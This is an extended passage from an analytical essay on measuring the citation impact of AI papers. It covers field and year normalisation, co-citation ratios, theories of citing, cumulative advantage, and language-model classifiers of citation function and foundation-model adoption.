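The same curve helps interpret CVPR's h-index of 634. The h-index is the point on the curve where rank and citations are equal, so *h* = *C*^(1/(1+α)). If a conference doubles in size and its new papers have the same spread of citations as its old ones, its h-index is multiplied by 2^(α/(1+α)). When α is 1.2, that is a 46% rise, although no paper has gained a citation. Size and age must therefore explain part of the differences between conferences, and Li and colleagues note that ICLR only began in 2013. These factors do not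 explain everything, since the web and retrieval group has about as many papers as the machine learning group and a much flatter curve.

The study also measured how quickly papers collect citations. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to get there fell from about 1,150 days for the oldest papers to about 700 for the newest. Vision papers were the fastest, at around 800 days over the whole period, while web and retrieval papers went from about 1,000 days to 800. For the most-cited fifth of papers, the time to reach 100 citations fell from about 1,100 days to 800 between 2010 and 2019, and in vision it fell from 1,100 to 400. Li and colleagues credit preprints and shared code for the general trend. They suggest that vision moves faster because it has standard benchmark datasets that let researchers test a new method quickly.

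Some of the acceleration comes from how it was measured. A paper from 2023 was counted only if it reached 25 citations within a year or two, while a paper from 2003 had two decades, so the newest group is missing its slow papers. This can't account for much of the drop in time to 25 citations between 2010 and 2019, because those papers had at least five years to get there.

Publication dates are a bigger problem. The study's fastest vision paper, on the CSWin Transformer, reached 25 citations in a single day, which is only possible if people were already citing the preprint. As more authors post preprints months before a conference, the measured time to 25 citations shrinks even if readers cite no faster. Among the fastest machine learning papers, AlexNet reached 25 citations in 20 days and the paper on generative adversarial networks did so in 17. The study dates both to 2017, when they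 were already famous, although they came out in 2012 and 2014. An error like this also puts a paper in the wrong reference set, so any normalised count compares it with papers years younger.

### Counting over a fixed window

A simple way to handle age is to count only the citations a paper receives within a fixed period after publication, called a citation window. The *n*-year count, *C*ₙ, is the number of citations a paper receives in its first *n* years. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) used windows of three and ten years to measure short-run and long-run impact across more than a million publications.

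The window treats papers of different ages alike, but it excludes any that are too new. In December 2026, a ten-year window excludes the 2017 transformer paper, and a five-year window excludes every paper since the end of 2021. Short windows include more papers but understate the influence of those that researchers take up late, which bibliometricians call sleeping beauties. A window also doesn't correct for growth in the number of papers or changes in citation habits. Many more papers appear in the five years after a 2021 paper than in the five years after a 2001 paper, and their reference lists are longer.

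### Dividing by the average

The usual remedy for differences between fields and years is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its reference set. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, call the result the normalised citation index and write it as

*NCI* = *C* / *m*

where *C* is the paper's citation count and *m* is the mean count of all papers from the same field and year. A score of 1 means that the paper has exactly the average number of citations, and a score of 2 means twice the average. Commercial tools offer the same ratio under names such as "field weighted citation impact".

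In an invented example, a vision paper and a web-search paper come out in the same year. The vision paper has 300 citations, and the average vision paper has 100. The web-search paper has 90 citations, and the average web-search paper has 20. Dividing each paper's citations by its subfield's average gives 300/100 = 3.0 for the vision paper and 90/20 = 4.5 for the web-search paper. The web-search paper did better relative to its subfield, although it has less than a third of the citations.

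Now suppose the database labels both subfields "artificial intelligence". If it holds three vision papers for every five web-search papers, the average across both is 50 citations. The vision paper then scores 300/50 = 6.0 and the web-search paper scores 90/50 = 1.8, which reverses their order. Both calculations are correct. The vision paper has 3.3 times as many citations, so it ranks higher whenever the average for its reference set is less than 3.3 times the average for the web-search paper's set. The vision average is five times the web-search average when the subfields are separate, but combining them gives both papers the same average.

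Bibliometricians usually score a group of papers, such as the output of a laboratory or a conference, by averaging the individual scores. This average is called the mean normalised citation score. An older method adds up the group's citations and divides the total by the sum of the expected citations. If a laboratory produced just the two papers above, its mean normalised citation score would be (3.0 + 4.5)/2 = 3.75, but the older method would give (300 + 90)/(100 + 20) = 3.25. The older method gives more weight to the subfield with more citations.

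A paper that belongs to two fields needs a single expected citation count. *Field normalization of scientometric indicators* (Waltman and van Eck, 2018) describes using the harmonic mean of the two fields' averages, which gives the same result as scoring the paper in each field and averaging the scores. If vision papers average 100 citations and web search papers average 20, the harmonic mean is 33.3. A paper in both fields with 90 citations then scores 2.7, which is the average of its scores of 0.9 in vision and 4.5 in web search.

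Dividing by the mean can make well-cited AI papers look below average, because a few papers hold most of the citations and raise the mean. Suppose a reference set has 200 papers, of which 199 average 20 citations and one has 20,000. The mean is about 120, so a paper with 100 citations scores 0.83. Without the most-cited paper, the mean would be 20 and the same paper would score 5. Machine learning papers from 2017 have this problem because their reference set includes "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer.

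### Logarithms and percentiles

One way to limit the effect of a single very large count is to use logarithms. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, replaced each citation count *c* with ln(1 + *c*) and then divided by the average of these values for the same field and year:

score = ln(1 + *c*) / mean of ln(1 + *c*)

The formula adds 1 to each citation count before taking the logarithm because many papers have no citations, and the logarithm of zero does not exist. The average score for each reference set is still 1, but the scores are harder to interpret. A paper that scores 2 does not have twice as many citations as the average paper, and the logarithm shrinks large differences between highly cited papers.

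Another option is to ignore the size of the counts and use only their order. A paper's percentile rank is the share of its reference set with fewer citations. *Methods for the generation of normalized citation impact scores in bibliometrics* (2014) recommends calculating it as

percentile = (*i* − 0.5) / *n* × 100

where *n* is the number of papers in the set and *i* is the paper's position, counting up from the least cited. Subtracting 0.5 makes the average percentile exactly 50 in every set, so a reader can compare percentiles from different fields.

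The table shows how each method scores papers in the set of 200, assuming one paper has 100 citations and the 198 below it have about 20 each.

| Paper | Citations | Divided by mean | Log score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading paper | 20,000 | 167 | 3.2 | 99.75 |
| Well-cited paper | 100 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 99.25 |
| Typical paper | 20 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 49.5 |

Dividing by the mean makes the well-cited paper look mediocre, while taking logarithms puts it clearly above the typical papers. Its percentile is near the top, but only half a percentile point below that of a paper with 200 times as many citations. Percentiles therefore work well for describing ordinary papers but poorly for showing how far ahead the famous ones are.

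The same idea gives a popular measure for groups, the top-10% share, which is the proportion of a group's papers that are among the most-cited tenth of their field and year. *Count highly-cited papers instead of papers with h citations* recommends counting such papers instead of using the h-index, which doesn't adjust for field or year. To compare readability, Rangarajan and Krishnan ranked NeurIPS papers by citations within each year and found that the abstracts of the top tenth were slightly easier to read than those of the bottom tenth, by 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

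Ties make the top-10% share hard to calculate for new papers, because most have only a few citations. Suppose that 7 of a workshop's 100 papers have three or more citations, 8 have exactly two, and the rest have one or none. A cut-off could put 7 or 15 papers in the top 10%, but not 10. One solution is to count each of the eight tied papers as three-eighths of a top-10% paper.

### Adjusting without field labels

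Every method so far, except the fixed window, requires someone to decide which field a paper belongs to. Two other methods are designed to avoid this.

One is to weight each citation by the length of the list it comes from. If a paper has citations from works with *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on references, its score is

1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃ + …

Fractional counting divides each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, so every citing paper has a total weight of 1. The average NeurIPS paper had 11 references in 1987 and 61 in 2022, so a citation from an average paper would count for 1/11 in 1987 and 1/61 in 2022. Fields with long reference lists then no longer have more influence on the totals, but fast-growing subfields still do, because they have more citing papers per cited paper.

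The method also depends on databases recording whole reference lists. *Change of perspective* reports that humanities papers average 23.07 references, of which only 2.41 link to a record in Web of Science. A citation from such a paper could count for 1/23 or for more than 1/3, depending on whether the calculation includes the unlinked references. The same question applies to AI papers, which often cite software and technical reports.

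The Relative Citation Ratio takes a different route. Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016), in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, developed it at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. It builds a separate reference set for every paper from co-citations. Two papers are co-cited if they appear in the same reference list, so the other papers in the lists that cite a paper show what its readers consider related work. The calculation has four steps:

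1. Divide the paper's citations by the number of years since publication, leaving out the year of publication itself. This is its article citation rate.
2. Collect all the papers that are co-cited with it, and average the citation rates of the journals they appeared in. This is the field citation rate.
3. Take a benchmark group of papers, in this case ones funded by a standard type of NIH grant, and fit a line that predicts their article citation rates from their field citation rates. Use the line for the paper's year to turn its field citation rate into an expected rate.
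4. Divide the article citation rate by the expected rate.

Suppose a paper from 2020 collected 60 citations from 2021 to 2023, or 20 a year, and its field citation rate is 8. If the benchmark line is 1 + 0.6 × field rate, the expected rate is 5.8 and the ratio is 20/5.8, or about 3.4. The paper was cited about 3.4 times as often as NIH-funded work in a similar area.

Hutchins and colleagues used journal citation rates in the second step because a paper with few citations has too few co-cited papers to give a stable average of those papers' own citation counts. Each new citation adds about 18 co-cited papers. The team also found that papers shared more wording in their titles and abstracts with their co-cited papers than with other articles in the same journal, which supports the idea that co-citation identifies closely related papers.

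Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, doubt that the ratio reliably compares papers across fields and years. They examined highly cited articles from 42 meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) and found that, on average, 80% of the co-cited papers had been co-cited only once. Many of these had little to do with the article's topic. They also argue that the ratio undervalues old work, because a paper's yearly citation rate must eventually fall as it ages, while the journal rates describe only an article's first two years. For new papers, a small difference in dates can double the ratio, because citations are divided by one year instead of two.

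Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017) call these concerns unfounded in *Additional support for RCR*, though they accept that the ratio is noisy for very recent papers. They had already found that the ratio fell by 0.1 or more between 2012 and 2014 for only 0.2% of more than 200,000 articles. Janssens and colleagues answer that two years is too short to show the effect. That objection is especially strong for AI, where a method that everyone uses can become obsolete in a few years.

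The ratio is also hard to apply to AI research in practice. The public tool that calculates it covers only papers in PubMed, the biomedical literature database, and the field citation rate depends on journals, while most leading AI papers appear at conferences. Someone could adapt the method by giving conferences their own citation rates. Another difficulty is that AI methods spread into other sciences. If biologists start to cite a vision paper alongside articles from heavily cited biology journals, the paper's expected citation rate rises, so its ratio can fall just as it is becoming useful to more people. Hutchins and colleagues defend such a drop as possibly accurate, because the paper may have less influence on its new, larger audience.

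### Why field labels fit AI badly

*The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (Bornmann, Marx and Barth, 2013) describes an ideal procedure in which every paper has one principal field and receives a citation percentile within it. This works well where an established classification exists, but AI has several incompatible classifications.

Large databases use broad field labels. Smyth and Cunningham divided almost 17 million articles among 23 fields, using the first label that Semantic Scholar gives each article. A paper on language models is therefore compared with work on databases, networks and the theory of algorithms. Ding and colleagues drew their comparison sample using the 26 OpenAlex fields, which have the same problem. Rangarajan and Krishnan instead defined machine learning by a preprint's main arXiv category. Their 11 categories include robotics, human–computer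 interaction, and computers and society, which Li and colleagues' five subfields leave out or treat differently.

Sorting papers by conference, as Li and colleagues did, is more precise but still misplaces many of them. Four of the five most-cited papers in their general AI group are about images, including Inception-v4, an image-recognition network, and a method for drawing more accurate boxes around objects. They count as general AI because they appeared at AAAI. Faster R-CNN, an object detector, counts as machine learning because it appeared at NeurIPS. A typical general AI paper, perhaps on planning or logic, is therefore compared with vision papers from the same conference.

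A single idea can spread across subfields, as the transformer did. Researchers designed it for translation, a language task, and published it at a machine learning conference. Li and colleagues' lists of the most-cited papers now include BERT, a transformer for language, in natural language processing; Swin Transformer in vision; and Informer, a transformer for forecasting, in general AI. Each of these papers has a different reference set, although all three adapt the same architecture.

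Li and colleagues tested how separate the subfields are by comparing the number of citations from one subfield to another with the number that would occur if authors cited at random. They calculated the expected number as

*E* = (*N*ᵢ/*N*) × (*N*ⱼ/*N*) × *T*

where *N*ᵢ and *N*ⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, *N* is the number in all five, and *T* is the total number of citations. Vision papers cite other vision papers 5.3 times as often as expected, and the figures for language (4.6) and web and retrieval (4.4) are similar, so these subfields are real communities. But the general AI papers' rate of citing one another fell from 2.0 times the expected number to 0.4. By this measure, papers from AAAI and IJCAI no longer form a field, and an average across them is an average of papers that have little to do with one another.

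The borders between the other subfields are also weakening. Citations from vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times the expected number, and those from language to machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1 times. Li and colleagues also mapped the papers by the similarity of their text. The subfields were mostly distinct from 2000 to 2009, but by 2020 to 2024 they had merged into one dense mass. Such maps compress hundreds of dimensions into two, so their distances are only a rough guide, but they show the same trend as the citations. A field label that worked for a 2005 paper may therefore not work for one from 2024.

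Finer field labels would not settle how to compare papers fairly. Waltman and van Eck show why with an example from their own discipline, which can be adapted to AI. Vision papers have more citations than web-search papers, so someone might compare papers only within vision. But object detection papers may have more citations than medical imaging papers, so the comparison narrows to object detection, and then to fast detectors for video. Each step removes a difference that might be an unfair advantage or might be a sign that the work matters more. Eventually every paper is in its own reference set and has an average score. Waltman and van Eck conclude that choosing how narrow the comparison should be is a normative decision, for which there is no objective method.

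The choice of field classification measurably affects normalised citation scores. Haunschild, Daniels and Bornmann (2021), in *Scores of a specific field-normalized indicator calculated with different approaches of field-categorization*, applied one formula to the same Web of Science data with six field classifications. Some of the scores agreed at least moderately, but others differed more, even between classifications that were both based on citations. Waltman and van Eck compared two classifications for 130 research groups at a European university, one that assigns papers to about 250 fields by journal and one with about 4,000 fields that an algorithm built from citations. The groups' mean normalised citation scores under the two classifications had a correlation of 0.91, but the top-10% share changed by more than five percentage points for one group in seven. These groups had at least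 50 papers each, so some of the errors could cancel out, which can't happen with a single paper.

### Whether to adjust at all

The best evidence for normalising comes from comparisons between distant disciplines. *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality* calculates exchange rates, which convert citations in one field into citations in another. Ten citations for an average article in science as a whole are equivalent to 12.1 in clinical medicine and 4.4 in engineering. Differences in citation habits between fields accounted for 14% of the inequality in articles' citation counts before this conversion and about 2% after it. At least 86% of the inequality has other causes, so most of the gap between highly cited and rarely cited papers remains after any adjustment for field.

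Ioannidis and colleagues accept the reasons for normalising but warn that it can remove real differences between fields and years. Fields are unlikely to contribute equally to knowledge, and good researchers tend to move to the ones making progress. Similarly, a paper in the top 10% of a year with major advances may matter more than one in the top 1% of a year with few. Percentiles cannot show this, because the top 10% always contains a tenth of the year's papers, however important they are.

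Noise in the citation counts of the newest papers is also a concern. In March 2016, a paper from January 2015 had been out for 14 months and a paper from December 2015 for three, but both were in the 2015 reference set. AI's conference calendar makes this worse. ICLR takes place in the spring and NeurIPS in December, while preprints of NeurIPS papers often appear in the middle of the year.

Li and Jacobson (2026) do not normalise by year in *MIRAI*, partly because of this problem. Their system, trained on part of a collection of nearly three million arXiv papers, predicts a paper's impact from its title, abstract and date. They count citations over a fixed window of up to five years and take the logarithm, ln(1 + *C*ₙ), without dividing by any average. They also do not normalise by field, because Semantic Scholar's labels are too coarse and a single label often misdescribes interdisciplinary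 work. Instead, the model can infer a paper's field from its text and use its date to learn how citations change over time.

Li and Jacobson's argument about fields is convincing for AI, for the reasons above, but their argument about years is weaker. The noise that Ioannidis and colleagues describe comes from counting all citations up to one common date. If citations are instead counted over each paper's first five years, papers from January and December are on equal terms, and an average over thousands of them is quite stable. Li and Jacobson recognise that citation patterns change from year to year, and their model can adjust because it receives the date as an input. A reader comparing the five-year counts of a 2013 paper and a 2021 paper has no such model and still needs to know the average for each year.

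Li and Jacobson correct their other measure of impact, PageRank, for the growth of the literature. PageRank gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. The average score in a network of *N* papers is always 1/*N*, so scores shrink as the literature grows. To prevent this, Li and Jacobson multiply each score by *N* before taking the logarithm.

There is a strong case for adjusting AI papers' citation counts for date and a weaker one for adjusting them for subfield. Counting citations over a fixed period from the day each paper first appeared, then calculating its percentile among papers from the same few months, avoids most of the problems above, but it doesn't work for papers too new to have completed that period. Correcting for subfield is worthwhile when comparing work as different as object detection and web search. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend trying several assumptions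 and, where the results conflict, finding out why. The results for the invented vision and web-search papers conflict only because they depend on whether the two subfields count as one field, so anyone comparing the papers has to decide that before choosing a formula.

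## Influence and the reasons papers are cited

Adjusting a citation count for date and subfield makes it easier to compare with other counts, but doesn't show why researchers cited the paper. They may have built on it, needed a reference for a familiar fact, or cited it because everyone else in the area does. How well a count reflects influence depends on how common each of these reasons is.

### What influence means

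A paper's influence is the difference between the work that followed it and the work that would have followed if the paper had never appeared. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every estimate of influence includes a guess about what other researchers would have done without the paper. Most would have used the next-best method or waited until someone else found the same thing.

Papers that are mentioned, used, widely known or first to describe an idea usually have influence in this sense, but not always. An author can mention a paper that had no effect on the work, or use one when an equally good alternative was available. Many people may know of a paper only because it is famous. A paper can be the first to describe an idea and have no influence if the people who later made the idea work had never come across it.

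Simultaneous discovery is a hard case for the definition. If two teams publish the same result within a few months, losing either paper would have delayed the field by a few months, but losing both might have delayed it by years. The pair can therefore have great influence although each paper has little. ResNet is partly such a case. Highway networks, which Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber posted in May 2015, also let the signal bypass layers of a deep network, through gates that the network learns to open and close. ResNet, which appeared that December, uses simpler shortcuts without gates and cites highway networks as concurrent work. Without ResNet, someone would probably have tried removing the gates before long, so its influence is likely smaller than first place on *Nature*'s list suggests, though how much smaller is a matter of judgement.

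A rival's paper can reduce a paper's influence. This may seem unfair, but influence is not a reward. Two people who independently make the same discovery both deserve credit, and how their peers divide it is a separate question. The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) uses such cases to study recognition. When two people make nearly the same contribution and the better-known one gets most of the recognition, their contributions can't explain the difference.

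Researchers may also cite a tool by habit, without reading the paper that introduced it. "Generalized gradient approximation made simple", a 1996 physics paper that was the fourth most referenced work in 2023, gives a fast way to approximate how electrons interact in a material. Kieron Burke, who co-wrote it, told Van Noorden he doubts that many of the researchers who cite it have read it. He thinks citing the main methods has become customary in this area, partly because several approximations compete and readers need to know which one a calculation used.

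Those citations accurately record use, and people can benefit from a method without reading the paper that introduced it. But many of the citing researchers could have used a competing approximation instead. The paper's influence on each of them is the difference between its method and the best substitute. That difference may be small for one calculation and still add up to a lot over tens of thousands. The same reasoning applies to Adam, which is one of several methods for training neural networks.

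### Ideas that nobody cites any more

Sometimes an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. The paper's influence is enormous under the counterfactual definition, but its citation count hardly reflects it.

In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured how often articles discuss an idea without citing its source. They applied a topic model, which finds words and references that tend to occur together, to the text around citations in physics papers. The model identified phrases that almost always refer to one topic, such as "quantum discord", and the papers usually cited for it. The researchers counted a hidden citation whenever an article used one of these phrases but cited none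 of the corresponding papers.

An article makes a hidden citation when it uses the phrase for a topic without citing a source for it. Across 343 topics in physics, hidden citations averaged 0.98 for every explicit one. The chance that an article using a topic's phrase would also cite a source fell by about 20% over 20 years. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as explicit ones, and including them moved it from eighth to first in the study's ranking. Hidden citations were most common for the topics that people discussed most. The number of citations a topic already had made almost no difference to the chance that an article would cite its source.

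Some of the missing credit goes to other papers, often reviews, that cite the original. In most of the topics the team traced, about 60% of the articles with a hidden citation cited such a paper. The team also found hidden citations in computer science, including for a topic as recent as deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error.

Meng and colleagues call their results for individual papers provisional, because the method works on topics and has to divide each topic's hidden citations among several papers. A more basic limit is that someone can use a phrase without owing much to its source, so hidden citations are better evidence that an idea has spread than that its original paper was necessary.

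Obliteration is also a flattering explanation for a low citation count. Merton suggested that it was why his early work on focus groups got so little attention. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, found that the citation record didn't fit this explanation. Merton's work looked more like a source that was neglected until researchers rediscovered it.

Schmidhuber, who is also a co-author of the LSTM paper, has a related complaint about AI. He told Van Noorden that the field is "rife with plagiarism" and that some of its most famous papers failed to cite the original work, which dates from when computing was millions of times more expensive. His own early papers are among those that could gain citations, but the complaint may still be right. What it implies about influence depends on whether the later authors knew the older work, which a reference list that omits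 it doesn't show. If they knew the work and left it out, its citation count understates its influence. If they found the idea independently, they may still owe the older work a citation as a matter of priority, but it didn't influence their paper.

### Debts or persuasion

There are two classic theories of why authors cite. Merton's holds that citations repay intellectual debts. His argument can be set out in four steps:

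1. Scientists establish that a discovery is theirs by publishing it, which lets everyone else use it.
2. What they keep is their peers' recognition, and other rewards, such as jobs and money, follow from that.
3. Anyone who uses the work therefore owes its author recognition, which a citation provides. Leaving the citation out is a kind of theft.
4. Scientists absorb this rule and generally follow it.

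If all four are true, reference lists record what authors used, and a citation count shows how much later work drew on a paper. The theory still doesn't treat the count as a measure of approval, since Merton says a reference recognises a claim whether the citing author accepts or rejects it.

The fourth step is the weakest. Cronin (1984), in *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication*, points out that citation indexes rely on the assumption that authors cite consistently, while anecdotal evidence suggests that many cite by reflex. He also quotes a 1960 complaint that few people had tried to find out whether scientists hold the values that others attribute to them.

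Merton would reply that a rule is easiest to see when someone breaks it, and scientists do treat plagiarism as a serious offence. This is good evidence for a rule against copying without credit. It is much weaker evidence that authors cite everything they used, or only what they used, and both must be roughly true for citation counts to measure influence.

Hidden citations are also a problem for the theory, since they draw on earlier work without citing it. Merton answers that they are not really exceptions, because knowledgeable readers recognise the source without a reference. That may save the rule, but citation counts still miss this influence.

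The main rival is the constructivist theory, which Nigel Gilbert put forward in 1977 in an article called "Referencing as Persuasion". It also has four steps:

1. Authors have to convince readers that their results are new, important and correct.
2. Readers already accept certain papers as important and correct, and a new result looks stronger when its authors connect it to these.
3. Authors therefore choose references with their expected readers in mind.
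4. References that persuade readers need not be the ones that shaped the work.

On this theory, a citation count measures how useful a paper is as an authority. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) reports an earlier estimate that about 25% of citations in prestigious science journals misrepresent their source. This fits the theory, because authors who were carefully acknowledging what they had learned from a paper would presumably misrepresent it less often.

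One objection is that a paper has to earn its authority somehow. If readers trust the ResNet paper because networks with its shortcut connections work, then authors who cite it to impress those readers are still responding indirectly to its influence. Constructivists can answer that a paper's reputation may outlast the reasons for it, or rest on little more than earlier citations.

Gilbert's theory also has trouble explaining citations that don't serve to persuade. For example, a materials scientist cites Burke's paper to tell readers which approximation the calculation used. Hidden citations seem hard for the theory to explain too, because authors who wanted borrowed authority would be unlikely to leave out the most celebrated papers. Gilbert's supporters could reply that no one needs to argue for an idea that everyone accepts. But Merton's theory explains hidden citations as well, so they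 do little to settle the dispute.

Most reference lists probably contain both kinds of citation. A typical AI paper opens by citing well-known work that places it in a fashionable area, and later cites the model, dataset and optimiser it uses. The proportion of each kind matters more for interpreting citation counts than which theory is right in general, and measuring it requires examining citations one by one.

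### How a small lead grows

Even if authors only cite papers they have used, they can only use papers they have found, and they find many of them through earlier citations. A paper with many citations therefore tends to get more. Price (1976), in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*, modelled this as a situation in which success breeds success. In the simplest version, the chance that the next citation goes to paper *i* is

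*P*(*i*) = (*k*ᵢ + 1) / Σⱼ (*k*ⱼ + 1)

where *k*ᵢ is the number of citations the paper already has and the sum covers all the papers. Adding 1 gives a new paper some chance of a first citation. A paper loses no weight when an author passes over it, but its chance falls as others gain.

Suppose two equally good papers on the same topic appear on the same day. Every later author cites exactly one of them, and each paper's chance of being chosen is proportional to one plus the number of citations it already has. The first author is equally likely to choose either. If that author cites paper A, A has a two-thirds chance of getting the next citation. Over a long run, A's share of the citations settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. So half the time, one of these equally good papers ends up with more than three times as many citations as the other.

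Early leads tend to last. If A has 7 of the first 10 citations, the weights are 8 and 4, so A's expected share of future citations is two-thirds. After another 1,000 citations, the expected counts are about 674 and 336, and A's expected lead is about 337, up from 4.

In a growing field, the same rule favours early papers. If each new paper cites *m* others, the *i*-th paper in a field of *n* papers can expect about

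(*n*/*i*)^(*m*/(*m* + 1)) − 1

citations. With 10,000 papers and 50 references in each, the 100th paper can expect about 90 citations and the 5,000th about one, though the model treats them as equally good.

The model leaves out quality, so it can show how much inequality arises without differences in quality. It doesn't show that AI papers got their citations this way, because the distribution would also be heavy-tailed if a few papers were far more useful than the rest. The model also has no ageing, so its early leaders never fade, as real ones such as AlexNet do. Merton likewise expected other forces to stop advantages from growing without limit.

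When two papers are close to equal, the one with the better-known author can get more recognition. Merton describes two papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published back to back in 1966. The one with Hubby as senior author described a method and had about 310 citations. The other, with Lewontin as senior author, applied the method to natural populations and had about 525. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the gap to Lewontin being better known among the population geneticists who read the papers. Merton calls this pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The comparison is imperfect because some readers may have cared more about the results than the method. In AI, readers seem to prefer methods to results.

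### Sorting citations by function

A citation's function is the reason the author included it, such as to give background, use a method, extend earlier work or criticize it. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra proposed one of the first schemes for classifying citations by function in 1975. It divides them into essential, supplementary and negational citations, each with two subtypes. Later schemes were designed for use with software.

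| Scheme | Categories |
|---|---|
| Chubin and Moitra (1975) | essential: basic or subsidiary; supplementary: additional information or perfunctory; negational: partial or total |
| ACL-ARC (2018) | background, motivation, uses, extension, comparison or contrast, future work |
| SciCite (2019) | background, method, result |

ACL-ARC and SciCite are collections of hand-labelled citations for training and testing classifiers. ACL-ARC has 1,941 citations from computational linguistics, and SciCite is more than five times as large and covers several fields. Neither dataset has a category for influence, but "uses" and "extension" come closer than "background".

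Gilbert doubted that readers could agree on such labels, and used one of Chubin and Moitra's own footnotes as an example. The footnote credits Price with a distinction between references and citations, which it says Gilbert and Steve Woolgar "then reiterated". This may be a quiet rebuke, because Gilbert and Woolgar had not cited Price where they introduced the distinction. That would make the citation negational, but it would look routine to anyone who didn't know all three texts.

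In *Scaling In, Not Up?*, Simons (2026) gave the same footnote to GPT-5. Over 30 runs with only the footnote's text, the model consistently classified the citation as supplementary. Simons then gave it the full texts and asked for other readings, and it produced 450 over 90 runs. It often identified the same clues as Gilbert, but was more likely to interpret them as an account of the idea's history than as a rebuke. Changing the prompt changed which readings were common. A classifier can therefore be consistent on a case where informed readers disagree.

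Most citations are easier to classify than this one. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) tested eight open-weight language models on the citation datasets ACL-ARC and SciCite and scored them by macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of a classifier's labels for that category that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the categories, so rare categories matter as much as common ones. A perfect classifier scores 1.

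The best prompts scored 0.62 on ACL-ARC and 0.76 on SciCite. Smaller models trained on the labelled examples did better, scoring 0.70 and 0.85. The ACL-ARC figures are less certain because that test had only 92 citations across six categories. The eight prompted models have 8 to 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems, so better results are probably possible. Models that saw only the authors' names, not the citing sentence, scored between 0.09 and 0.35.

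At this level of accuracy, classifiers are more useful for describing thousands of citations than for judging the citations to a particular paper. Their errors matter most for measuring influence, because citations that extend earlier work are rare, and even a small share of background citations mislabelled as extensions can outnumber them.

Semantic Scholar uses a classifier to label some citations across its database "highly influential", based on factors including how often the citing paper refers to the earlier one and the wording around each mention. Each paper therefore has a count of highly influential citations alongside its total. Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, which runs the database, described the approach in 2015. Their classifier was designed to find citations in which the citing paper used or extended the earlier work. At a setting where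 it found 90% of them, 65% of the citations it flagged were correctly identified. If 150 of a paper's 1,000 citations were of this kind, the classifier would flag about 208, about 73 of them wrongly.

Counting mentions also puts tools at a disadvantage. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, studied the full text of about 3.2 million papers. They separated citations to a work that the author takes as a self-contained component from citations to a work that extends an existing line of research. Component citations were the most likely to mean that the author had used the work, but authors mentioned these works 1.31 times per paper on average, compared with 1.82 for the extensions. Their example is "Attention is all you need", which mentions layer normalisation only briefly, although this technique for stabilising training is part of the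 transformer itself. A label that relies heavily on repeated mentions could easily miss that citation.

### Foundation models in half a million papers

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, measured how many papers that cite an AI model also use it. They studied foundation models, which are expensive to build but can be adapted by others to many tasks. They selected 1,629 models released by 2024 from a list by the research organisation Epoch AI, then used Semantic Scholar to collect 522,248 papers that cite them. From these papers they extracted 1,432,152 in-text citations, each with about three sentences of context.

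GPT-4.1-mini sorted every citation into one of three functions:

- Background: the authors only refer to the model.
- Uses: they run the model without changing it.
- Extends: they train it further, for example on their own data.

The team counted a paper as extending a model if any of its citations of that model was labeled an extension, as using the model if any was labeled a use and none an extension, and as background otherwise. One wrong label can therefore misclassify a whole paper. In a sample the team checked by hand, the classifier had mistaken 2.8% of background citations for uses and 1.8% for extensions. If the errors are independent, a paper with ten background citations has about a 38% chance of at least one wrong label. The team estimated these false positives and subtracted them. Without the correction, they would have overstated adoption (use or extension) by 22% and extension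 alone by 124%.

The corrected shares of all scientific publications are as follows.

| Most advanced function in the paper | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.19% | 2.5% |
| Uses | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Extends | 0.004% | 0.3% |

About 64% of the papers that cited a foundation model in 2024 cited it only as background. Over the last five years of the data, 26 papers cited a model for every 10 that adopted one, so counting every citing paper as an adopter would overestimate adoption by 160%. This is the clearest evidence that most citations of AI models do not report use, although a background citation can still acknowledge real influence, such as an idea taken from the model's paper.

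The models that scientists adopted were usually old. On average, a model was 3.3 years older than the paper using it in linguistics and chemistry, 4.7 years older in computer science and 6.0 in physics. The time it takes to finish and publish a paper accounts for some of this, but is unlikely to explain gaps of five or six years. In 2024, the adopted models were also small. Nearly three-quarters had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of new models had at least a billion. The average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average adopted one, whereas in 2015 the adopted models were 5.4 times larger than the new ones.

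Trišović and colleagues see scientists' use of older, smaller models as science falling behind the frontier. It may also be sensible, since a biologist who wants to count cells in an image may not need a model with a hundred billion parameters. Citations that report using a model mostly reflect which older models have become convenient. In computer science papers from 2019 to 2024, the most adopted model was a version of ResNet, with 12% of adoptions, followed by the language model BERT with 8%.

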